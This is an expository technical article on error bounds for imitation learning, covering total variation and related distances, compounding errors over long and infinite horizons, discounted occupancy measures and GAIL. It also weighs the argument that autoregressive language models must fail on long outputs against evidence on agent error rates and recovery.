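# Error bounds for imitation learning in total variation over infinite horizons

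## What is compared: policies, distances and horizons

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying another agent. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot control and computer games among its uses, and treats the training of language models as another case. An error bound for imitation is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much the copy's behaviour can differ from the original's. These theorems differ in what they compare, which distance they use and how long the comparison runs, so two results that look alike can guarantee different things.

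Suppose a company wants a self-driving van to copy one of its delivery drivers. The driver is the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour the learner copies. Most papers call the demonstrator the "expert", but Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator's behaviour is arbitrary and need not be optimal. The van's program is the imitator, which acts in the driver's place. Roads, traffic and customers make up the environment, which produces a new observation after each action. The history is everything that has happened so far. A state is a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the future, such as the van's position and speed and the cars around it. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action, given the current state or the whole history. At a certain crossroads, the driver's policy might be to turn right with probability 0.7 and left with probability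 0.3.

The state can be the entire history, as in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). No state then occurs twice, so the learner can never look up what the demonstrator did in the same state before.

The imitator normally sees the driver's turns but not the probability of each turn. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use the example of a crossroads to distinguish imitation from knowledge distillation, in which one neural network learns from the full set of probabilities that another produces. The imitator sees one turn per visit, right or left, so it needs many visits to tell a probability of 0.7 from 0.6.

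### Why copying differs from prediction

In ordinary supervised learning, a program learns to match inputs to correct answers. The standard theory assumes that all cases, in training and in use, come independently from one fixed distribution, so a wrong prediction does not affect later inputs. An imitator's actions break this assumption. As Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, the learned policy influences the inputs it will later face. If the van turns left where the driver would have turned right, its next input is a street that may not appear in the recordings. Its next choice is then partly guesswork, so small errors can compound. The difficulty disappears only when a run lasts a single step, where, as *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes, imitation is just traditional supervised learning.

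*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) makes the same point about sequential prediction in general, which includes language modelling. Foster and colleagues show that standard language-model training is an instance of behavioural cloning, which means fitting a policy to recorded demonstrations by supervised learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the environment only appends that token to the text. The text so far comes from the recorded data during training, but from the model itself during use.

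### Three distances between distributions

Suppose the driver turns right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3, while the van turns right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Three measures of this difference are common in the literature. In the table, p is the driver's probability of an action and q is the van's.

| Distance | Definition | Value here | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
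| Total variation (TV) | half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| KL divergence | sum of p × ln(p/q) | 0.022 | 0 to infinity |
| Squared Hellinger distance | sum of (√p − √q)² | 0.011 | 0 to 2 |

TV is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. With two actions, that event can be "turns right", and the difference is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The KL divergence is the expected log ratio of the two probabilities under the first distribution, which is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.108 − 0.086 = 0.022. It depends on the order of the distributions, though only slightly here, since the reverse order gives 0.023. For the squared Hellinger distance, the right turn contributes 0.0039 and the left turn 0.0072.

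The KL divergence can be infinite even when the TV and squared Hellinger distances are tiny. Suppose the driver takes a side street once in a hundred trips and the van never does. The ratio p/q for that action has a zero denominator, so the KL divergence is infinite, while TV is 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.01.

Pinsker's inequality bounds TV using KL, with KL ≥ 2 × TV², or equivalently TV ≤ √(KL/2). The bound can be nearly exact, as for the crossroads, where it gives a limit of 0.104 and the true value is 0.100. Pinsker did not publish this inequality. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) credits the proof to Csiszár and Kullback, with Kemperman reaching it independently soon after, and reports that Pinsker's own results combine into a version with a constant about 200 times worse. When KL exceeds 2, the inequality is uninformative because its limit is above 1, and TV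 never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), still gives a limit below 1 there, though only slightly. At KL = 3, the limit is 0.975.

No general inequality runs the other way, from a small TV to a small KL, as the side street shows. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a partial converse. If the second distribution gives every action a probability of at least η, then KL ≤ (2/η) × TV², which for the crossroads (η = 0.4) comes to 0.05. The guide also ties TV to the Hellinger distance H, the square root of the squared version, in both directions:

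H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H × √(1 − H²/4).

The crossroads figures are 0.0055, 0.100 and 0.105. Foster and colleagues use the looser but simpler form TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2 × TV. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 can therefore correspond to a TV of about 0.1, ten times as large, so comparing a bound in one measure with a bound in the other requires converting one of them first.

Definitions throughout this literature differ by factors of two. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, halve the squared Hellinger distance, so its maximum is 1 and the crossroads value is 0.0055. Foster and colleagues do not halve it. Conventions for TV also differ. *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszar's f-divergences. Part I* omits the factor of one half, so V can reach 2 and the bound is KL ≥ V²/2. *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) includes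 the half, which gives KL ≥ 2V². The two bounds are equivalent once V is rescaled, and *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) notes that authors use different conventions.

### What a small total variation distance promises

If two distributions p and q are 0.05 apart in TV, the probability of any event, such as a crash or a late parcel, differs by at most 0.05 between them. The same limit holds for the expected value of any loss or reward f that always lies between 0 and 1. The difference in expected value is the sum of f × (p − q) over all outcomes, which is largest when f is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. For that f, the sum is the difference in the probability of one event, the set of outcomes where p exceeds q, and it equals the TV distance.

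Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, uses the link in both directions. If an imitator's expected reward is within ε of the demonstrator's for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the imitator is within ε in TV. Conversely, if it is within ε in TV, its expected reward for every such function is within 2ε of the demonstrator's by Ciosek's lemma, or within ε by the argument above. Imitation learning uses TV largely because the learner never observes the reward, and a TV guarantee covers all possible rewards at once. The bound scales with the range of the reward. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the two expected totals differ by at most R × TV. If it lies between −R and R, they differ by at most 2R × TV.

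The guarantee is additive, so it is weak for rare disasters. Suppose the driver crashes on one trip in a thousand, and the distribution of the van's trips is within 0.05 of the driver's in TV. The van could then crash on as many as 51 trips in a thousand and still meet the guarantee.

### One action or a whole run

The last example applied TV to whole trips, while the crossroads example applied it to a single turn. The per-step gap is the distance between the two policies' action distributions in one situation. The trajectory gap is the distance between their distributions over whole runs. A run's probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. The environment's factors are the same for both policies, so any difference between the two distributions comes from the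 policies.

The per-step gap and the trajectory gap differ even in the simplest case. Suppose a trip passes two such crossroads, and the choice at one is independent of the choice at the other. The per-step gap is 0.10 at both. The driver turns right twice with probability 0.49 and the van with probability 0.36. No other event has a larger difference in probability, so the trajectory gap is 0.13. The per-step gap can also be larger than the trajectory gap. If the policies disagree completely on a street that neither the driver nor the van ever enters, the per-step gap there is 1, but it adds nothing to the trajectory gap.

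Theorems usually start from an average of per-step gaps, which depends on the situations included. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, average the per-step KL divergence over the states that the demonstrator visits. Behavioural cloning tries to reduce this average because it learns from recordings of the driver's situations, but the van will meet its own situations when it drives. Only the trajectory gap limits the probability of an event such as "at least one crash before noon", and bounding that gap using the average requires a proof.

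### Four meanings of an infinite horizon

The horizon, which papers write as H or T, is the number of steps over which the comparison runs. Much of the theory keeps it finite and lets it grow. Foster and colleagues work with episodes of exactly H steps, as do Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. A central question is whether the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows with H, with H squared, or not at all. Both papers fix the range of the total reward separately from H, so that the range doesn't grow merely because a longer run has more steps to score. A reward of up to 1 per step allows a total of H, whereas a single mark for a correct final answer allows a total of 1 however long the run. Results of this kind hold for every finite H, but they can become uninformative as H grows. For example, a bound of 0.01 × H on the trajectory gap is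 useless from H = 100 on, since TV never exceeds 1.

With discounting, the run has no last step. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, so the weights of an endless run add up to 1/(1−γ). Xu and colleagues call this total the effective horizon, and it replaces H in their bounds. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and all the steps after the 500th carry less than 1% of the weight. One can also read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) generates its demonstrations this way, so their lengths follow a geometric distribution. Under either reading, a failure in the distant future hardly counts. Policies are naturally compared here by their occupancy measures, which record how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair.

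A long-run average weights all steps equally. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) contrasts it with the episodic setting. The agent acts forever instead of restarting every H steps, and its score is the limit of the mean reward per step. Ciosek proves bounds for this setting, comparing how often each policy visits each state-action pair in the long run. A large one-time loss of reward does not change the average. Ciosek also assumes that every state is reachable from every other under either policy, which rules out irreversible mistakes.

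Closeness in long-run frequencies is also far weaker than closeness of whole runs. If the driver and the van meet the same crossroads forever, turning right with probability 0.7 and 0.6 respectively, independently each time, their long-run frequencies differ by 0.10. But by the law of large numbers, the share of right turns settles at 0.7 with probability 1 for the driver and probability 0 for the van, so the trajectory gap over the infinite run is 1, its maximum.

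For Cohen and colleagues, an infinite horizon means a single run that never restarts. A driving program has restarts if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Their other example is a sales representative who writes to a software company's potential clients. A relationship with a client cannot be restarted, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients want. They grant that where an accurate simulation does exist, the imitator could train there with methods that need restarts. Discounting and averaging are ways to score a run, whereas the absence of restarts constrains how the learner gets its data. It has to learn during the only run there will be, in an environment whose behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far. They therefore bound the probabilities of events in that run, and their main results do not involve reward.

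### The terms of a guarantee

Regret is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the imitator's. A typical theorem, in the form Viano and colleagues use, bounds regret by ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample of demonstrations.

Realizability is the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner considers. Cohen and colleagues require it for a countable list of candidate policies. Each candidate has a posterior weight, which is the probability the learner gives it after seeing the demonstrator's actions. Viano and colleagues instead assume that the learner can represent the demonstrator's value function, the total reward expected after each action. They show problems in which the value function is much easier to represent than the policy.

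In offline learning, the learner gets a fixed set of recorded runs and has no further contact with the demonstrator or the environment. In interactive learning, it can also make queries. Viano and colleagues, like Sriraman and colleagues, let the imitator act and ask the demonstrator what it would have done in the states the imitator visits. In the work of Cohen and colleagues, a query makes the demonstrator act in the imitator's place for that step. The difference is considerable when the imitator controls a single vehicle that could be lost, because advice about a bad turn does not stop the vehicle from taking it.

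## How a small gap per action grows over a run

The total variation gap between trajectory distributions is at most the sum of the expected per-step gaps. For instance, if the per-step gap averages 0.001, the distributions of 100-step trajectories are at most 0.1 apart.

### Adding up the per-step gaps

The proof uses a coupling, which generates two random runs together so that they agree as often as possible. At the crossroads, a single random draw can settle both turns. Both vehicles go right with probability 0.6, both go left with probability 0.3, and the driver goes right while the van goes left with probability 0.1. Each vehicle still turns right with the probability its policy requires (0.7 for the driver, 0.6 for the van), and they disagree with probability 0.1, which is the per-step gap. For any two distributions, the smallest achievable probability of disagreement equals their TV.

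Now let the driver and the van start from the same place, each in its own copy of the same town. While their histories are identical, one draw settles both actions. If the actions agree, both copies of the town can respond identically, because the response depends only on the history and the action. So until the first disagreement, the van is in a situation that the driver has also reached. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most the per-step gap at step t, averaged over the histories that the driver produces. Adding up these probabilities limits the chance that the two runs ever split. Runs that never split agree about every event, so the trajectory gap cannot exceed that chance:

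trajectory gap ≤ E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[d_T].

Here d_t is the gap at step t, and E is the average over the driver's histories. If these gaps average ε over the T steps, the bound is εT.

The sum does not include the van's behaviour on streets the driver never enters, because the van can reach them only after a split, which the bound already treats as a total loss. Data from the driver's own trips are therefore enough for a guarantee. The guarantee is pessimistic, though, because it treats a van that takes a different street and rejoins the route the same as one that never comes back.

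### From trajectory gap to regret

If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, a run's total reward lies between 0 and T. Regret is then at most T times the trajectory gap, which gives a bound of εT². Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010, defining ε as the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator encounters. The bound grows with T² because the imitator can err at any of T steps, and a single error can reduce the total reward by as much as T.

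The bound can be exact. Suppose a trip has 100 steps, and each step on the delivery route earns 1. At the first junction the driver always takes the ring road. The van takes the wrong turn there with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the driver perfectly. The wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits, where that step and all later ones earn 0. The van's average error over the driver's 100 situations is 0.1/100 = 0.001. The driver earns 100 and the van averages 90, so the regret is 10, which equals 0.001 × 100². Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper with the same arithmetic, in which the imitator's expected cost is (1 − εT) times the demonstrator's, plus εT². Foster and colleagues note that three states are enough for such an example.

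Regret is largest when all the error is at the first junction. If the van instead takes the motorway with probability 0.001 at every step, its regret over 100 steps is about 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the regret to about 18.8, so the growth is still close to quadratic.

Mistakes can also cancel out. Ross and colleagues quote a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for predicting a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. The formula matches a process in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake flips it back. With an error rate of 0.001 per prediction, a predictor would average 0.1 wrong outputs in 100 steps if it always saw the correct previous output, and about 4.7 if it had to rely on its own. Over very long sequences, the share of wrong outputs approaches one half.

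The εT² bound becomes uninformative once T reaches 1/ε, because regret cannot exceed T. The quadratic growth also depends on how the total reward scales with T. Foster and colleagues state the standard bound, up to a constant, as the range of the total reward times the horizon times the error rate, so it grows only linearly when the only reward is a single point at the end of the run. If the expert can always recover from a mistake within a few steps, an imitator that also trains on the situations its own actions lead to can avoid the quadratic growth.

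### Runs without end

Over an endless series of crossroads, the trajectory gap between the driver and the van is 1. The Hellinger affinity helps show how quickly the gap approaches 1. This affinity is the sum of √(p × q) over all actions, or 1 minus half the squared Hellinger distance. For one crossroads it is √0.42 + √0.12 ≈ 0.9945. When the steps are independent, the affinities multiply, so the affinity between whole runs of T crossroads is about 0.9945^T. The trajectory gap is at least 1 minus this affinity.

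| Crossroads passed | Lower limit from the affinity | Actual trajectory gap | Upper limit from coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1 |

After 100 crossroads, the event whose probability differs most between the driver and the van is "at least 66 right turns", at about 0.84 for the driver and 0.13 for the van. The coupling bound is already useless after 10 crossroads, when the actual gap is only 0.27.

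A constant per-step gap, however small, drives the trajectory gap to 1 in this setting. A gap that shrinks over time might not, and a theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 gives the required rate. The theorem covers independent steps at which both policies give positive probability to the same actions. Either the two distributions over infinite runs are mutually continuous, meaning they give probability zero to the same events, or some event has probability 1 for the driver and 0 for the van. The distributions are mutually continuous exactly when the squared Hellinger distances of all the steps have a finite sum.

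Suppose the driver turns right with probability 0.7 at every crossroads, while the van does so with probability 0.7 − 0.1/t at the t-th. The squared Hellinger distances shrink like 1/t² and add up to about 0.019, so the two distributions over infinite runs are mutually absolutely continuous and the trajectory gap stays below 0.14 however long the run. The coupling bound instead adds the per-step gaps of 0.1/t, whose sum grows without limit. It passes 1 after about 12,000 steps, and from then on the bound gives no information.

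If the gap is 0.1/√t instead, the squared distances shrink like 1/t. Their sum grows without bound and the trajectory gap tends to 1, but very slowly. After a million steps it is still at most about 0.4. A 1/√t rate is natural for a learner that keeps observing, since the error in a frequency estimated from t observations is typically of order 1/√t.

A driver who never turns left is harder to copy over a long run. The two policies no longer allow the same actions, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply, but the trajectory gap is simply the probability that the van has turned left at least once. If the van turns left with probability 0.1/t at step t, the gap is about 0.53 after 1,000 steps and tends to 1. When the demonstrator's choices are certain, the trajectory gap stays bounded below 1 only if the per-step gaps themselves have a finite sum.

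When steps depend on the past, the per-step gap varies from run to run, so one has to add up the squared distances along each run separately. There are then more than two possibilities. Suppose a depot assigns the van permanently to one of two districts. In the first, which it gets with probability 0.9, it copies the driver exactly. In the second, it turns right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7 at every step. The average per-step gap is 0.01, so the coupling bound reaches 1 after 100 steps, but the trajectory gap never exceeds 0.1. The trajectory gap tends to 1 only if the per-step gap persists in almost every run. A per-step gap of at least 0.1 after every possible history is enough, because each step then multiplies the affinity by at most 0.995.

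### The argument that long outputs must fail

A well-known argument against language models that write one token at a time uses similar arithmetic. LeCun (2024) called such models "doomed" in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. This falls below one half at 69 tokens when e = 0.01, and at 693 tokens when e = 0.001. LeCun thought the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, and according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide by then included the words "assuming independence of errors".

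The formula also appears in the coupling proof, where it limits how far apart two runs can be. If the per-step gap is ε after every history, two coupled runs stay identical for T steps with probability (1−ε)^T. LeCun's conclusion also requires that a run that leaves the path is wrong and stays wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it that can be tested by measurement: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable.

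The error rate often isn't constant. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark in which models write out long procedures, compared accuracy at different lengths with the curve expected from a constant error rate. Accuracy generally fell faster than that curve, although Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it on two kinds of task.

For agents that carry out whole tasks, it is less clear how the risk of failure changes over a run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a constant rate of failure per minute of the time a human would need, so that each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026, Ord concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this. Suppose some tasks carry a constant risk of 1% per minute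 and others a constant 10%. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the low-risk kind, so the curve flattens as if the risk fell during each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. Zhao applied this test to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. One version of the data suggested a rising rate for five frontier models. In a newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and a rising rate could simply mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

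Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give another argument against a constant error rate. They argue that only a few tokens, around 9% in one study they cite, depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest become rarer as context accumulates. If 9% of tokens depend on distant context at every length, the probability of success still decays exponentially, though more slowly. Their milder forecasts require the number of these tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which they hypothesize but have not measured.

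There is strong evidence against the assumption that errors are independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then fed them words one at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

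Errors also cluster in longer and more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. In the runs with every step labeled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in an older system, GPT-4 in the SWE-agent framework. The system's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

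At the same overall error rate, clustered errors can leave more runs error-free than independent errors would, though the remaining runs then contain more errors on average. Suppose an agent errs with probability 0.01 after a correct step and 0.12 after a wrong one, so about 1.1% of its steps are wrong overall. It has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, compared with 32% if errors occurred independently at the same rate.

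Agents can recover from some errors, but most go uncorrected. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Programming agents often failed to notice their errors but recovered through feedback from the environment, whereas agents operating computers noticed theirs and stayed stuck. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents on web tasks corrected 66 of 201 errors without help. The median recovery took two steps, and the longest took 48. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps.

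Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes left the error in their written reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They recovered much less often from wrong conclusions that they had reached on their own. Such recoveries made up at most 1.9% of all answers, partly because most of the reasoning was correct, but even among cases with a wrong conclusion the share was at most about one in nine. These recoveries exclude errors that a model fixed before finishing its reasoning.

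Partial recovery can make runs last much longer, but survival may still decay exponentially. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05 per step unless it recovers first. Without recovery, the share of surviving runs eventually halves about every 23 steps. It halves about every 40 steps if a third of errors end in recovery, and about every 240 if nine in ten do. Long enough runs still fail as long as each step carries some fixed risk of an irreversible error.

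Small gains in accuracy per step can also greatly extend the runs a model can complete, which weakens the claim that only a redesign can help. Sinha and colleagues point out that, under LeCun's own assumptions, a model with accuracy p per step succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes that length about ten times longer. In their tests, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which under those assumptions means roughly one error in ten thousand steps. Miranda adds that a system with a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, can discard a bad step and try again, so only errors the checker misses accumulate.

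A formal version of the argument in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the irreversibility explicit by assuming that adding tokens never reduces the distance between the model's text and a reference text. This is reasonable when the distance is a count of mismatched tokens, but not when it measures whether the final answer is correct, because a later line can repair an earlier mistake.

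Some failures on long outputs do not come from accumulated errors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) proves that, in a path-finding task, either of two problems can occur without the other. A model may learn the right plan but make an error somewhere along a long path, which backtracking might fix. Or training on correct prefixes may keep the model from learning the plan at all, in which case no correction during use can help.

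### When a trajectory gap near 1 is harmless

*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a version of the argument that doesn't require defining a wrong token. If a model's distribution differs from that of human text by any fixed KL divergence per step, a typical human text becomes exponentially less likely under the model than under the human distribution as the text gets longer. In the crossroads example, the KL divergence is about 0.0216 per step, so after 1,000 steps a typical sequence of the driver's turns is about e^21.6, or 2.4 billion, times as likely under the driver's policy as under the van's. One participant took this to mean that a long enough text leads a model into situations for which it has no examples.

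Another participant replied that nobody needs a nearly identical sequence of actions, only actions that make sense. The mathematics of TV supports this. Over a long run, the event that sets the trajectory gap may be one that nobody cares about, such as an unusually low share of right turns. If both streets at every crossroads lead to the customer equally fast and safely, the van delivers as many parcels as the driver and crashes no more often, even with a trajectory gap of 0.999. If each right turn instead earns a reward of 1, the van's regret over 1,000 steps is 100, far below the limit of 999 that the trajectory gap allows. The van at the motorway junction earned a tenth less than the driver, even though its trajectory gap was only 0.1.

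## Discounted horizons and visiting frequencies

Over an infinite horizon, the total variation distance between two policies' trajectory distributions can reach 1 even when the policies differ only in ways that don't matter. Discounting gives a milder comparison, which is easiest to understand by imagining that a run ends with probability 1−γ after each step. Counting from 0, step t then occurs with probability γ^t, which is its discount weight. The expected total reward of a run that ends this way therefore equals the expected discounted reward of an endless run.

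The occupancy measure ρ gives each pair of a state s and an action a the probability

ρ(s, a) = (1−γ) × the sum over all t of γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t).

This is also the probability that a trip ends just after action a in state s. The discounted reward is the average reward under ρ multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). So if every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, and the two policies' occupancy measures are η apart in TV, regret is at most 2·Rmax·η/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, regret cannot exceed 200·Rmax, so any bound above that is uninformative.

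### From the per-step gap to discounted regret

Behavioural cloning does not control the occupancy measure directly, only the average per-step KL divergence over the demonstrator's states. If that average is at most ε, Xu and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 2√2 · Rmax · √ε / (1−γ)².

The proof couples the driver's and the van's trips as before and ends both at the same random step. The final states can differ only if the actions differed at an earlier step, which has probability at most γ/(1−γ) times the average per-step gap. The final action can add one more average gap, so the occupancy measures differ by at most 1/(1−γ) times the average gap. Converting this difference into a difference in reward introduces the second factor of 1/(1−γ), and Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound in terms of KL instead of TV.

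Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same limit on the states in a different way. They use an operation that moves a distribution of states forward by one step of the van's driving and mixes in some fresh starts. The operation multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most γ, and it leaves only the van's state frequencies unchanged. Applied to the driver's frequencies, it shifts them by at most γ times the average gap. Repeating it leads to the van's frequencies, and the shifts add up to at most γ/(1−γ) times the average gap.

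With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound of Xu and colleagues is about 283·Rmax, which is uninformative. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it is about 28·Rmax. These figures are large partly because the proof uses a loose version of Pinsker's inequality. The sharp version halves both, which brings the first down to 141·Rmax, just inside the informative range.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019), an earlier version of the work, states the bound directly in TV, as 2·Rmax/(1−γ)² times the average per-step gap. A three-state example shows how tight this bound can be. From the starting state, one action leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step thereafter, and the other leads to a state with a reward of −1 at every step thereafter. The demonstrator chooses the better action with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the regret is 9.9. The per-step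 gap is 0.05 at the start and zero afterwards, and the start has 1% of the weight, so the average gap is 0.0005. The TV bound is therefore 10, while the KL bound is about 295.

Xu and colleagues conclude from this example that the quadratic dependence on the effective horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. That is right for the TV form. For the KL form, however, their calculation uses the KL divergence itself, whereas the theorem uses its square root, and a better bound is available. KL divergences add up exactly along a run, so the divergence between whole randomly ending trips is at most ε/(1−γ). Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to whole trips, gives

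regret ≤ √2 · Rmax · √ε / (1−γ)^1.5.

In the three-state example, this limit is about 15. The table gives the limits for γ = 0.99 in multiples of Rmax. Limits above 200 are uninformative.

| Average per-step KL | Bound of Xu and colleagues | Same bound, sharp Pinsker | Pinsker applied once to whole trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2,828 | 1,414 | 141 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 283 | 141 | 14 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 | 14 | 1.4 |

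The square root disappears if both policies are deterministic. Suppose also that the demonstrator's policy is one of |Π| candidates, and that the learner sees m state-action pairs drawn independently from the demonstrator's occupancy measure. With probability at least 1−δ, cloning's regret is then at most 2·Rmax·(ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/((1−γ)²m). For a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, about 34,000 pairs are enough to keep regret below 10·Rmax.

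### Matching visiting frequencies directly

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains the imitator to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the imitator's. The imitator trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. With a perfect discriminator, this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the average of their KL divergences to the midpoint between them. Xu and colleagues show that if this divergence is at most ε, regret is at most 2√2·Rmax·√ε/(1−γ). For ε = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 2.8·Rmax.

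This figure is not directly comparable with the 283 for cloning, because ε measures different things in the two bounds. A policy with an average per-step KL of 10⁻⁴ can have an occupancy measure whose KL divergence from the demonstrator's is up to 0.01, a hundred times larger. GAIL has the advantage of training on the quantity that determines regret, but it still has to make that quantity small. Xu and colleagues state that their result does not mean GAIL is better overall.

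Real discriminators are also imperfect. A discriminator that could represent only constant functions would never detect a difference, so any behaviour would pass. A richer set of discriminators detects more differences but needs more data to avoid overfitting. The finite-sample theorem of Xu and colleagues accounts for both effects, and it assumes that some weighted sum of possible discriminators equals the true reward, up to a constant. Regret still grows only linearly with the effective horizon.

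The experiments agree with the theory when data are scarce. On three simulated locomotion tasks with three demonstrations each, behavioral cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive.

Cloning needs only the driver's recordings, but GAIL also needs the van to drive during training, and make its early mistakes then, because the van's visiting frequencies depend on where it goes. In a comparison by Ciosek, GAIL took 500,000 steps in a simulated environment and nearly 3 hours 34 minutes to learn to control a hopping robot. Cloning took 17 seconds and no steps, but its policy performed worst of the five methods.

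A learned simulator could replace some of this driving, but it imitates the environment's responses, so its errors compound in the same way. Fan and Ramadge's bound implies that if a simulator has an average one-step TV error of 0.001, the error in its estimate of a policy's discounted reward can be 9.9 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, even for the policy that collected its training data. Xu and colleagues trained simulators adversarially on 20 runs per task, and these had smaller errors for that policy than simulators trained on one-step predictions. For any other policy, their bound adds a term that is still quadratic in the effective horizon. Fan and Ramadge show that short simulated runs starting from recorded real states reduce the error.

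### Equal frequencies, different runs

An occupancy measure records how often each action occurs in each state but not which actions occur together. Suppose one driver tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to turn left or right at every crossroads that day, while a second driver tosses a new coin at each crossroads. If the state contains only the crossroads, the two drivers have identical occupancy measures. Yet over ten crossroads the first driver never mixes left and right turns, while the second does so with probability 0.998, so the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is 0.998.

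The difference arises because the driver's policy depends on the history. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) uses the fact that every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. The two policies earn the same expected reward whenever each reward depends only on the current state and action. Their expected rewards would differ if the reward were for visiting both streets in one day.

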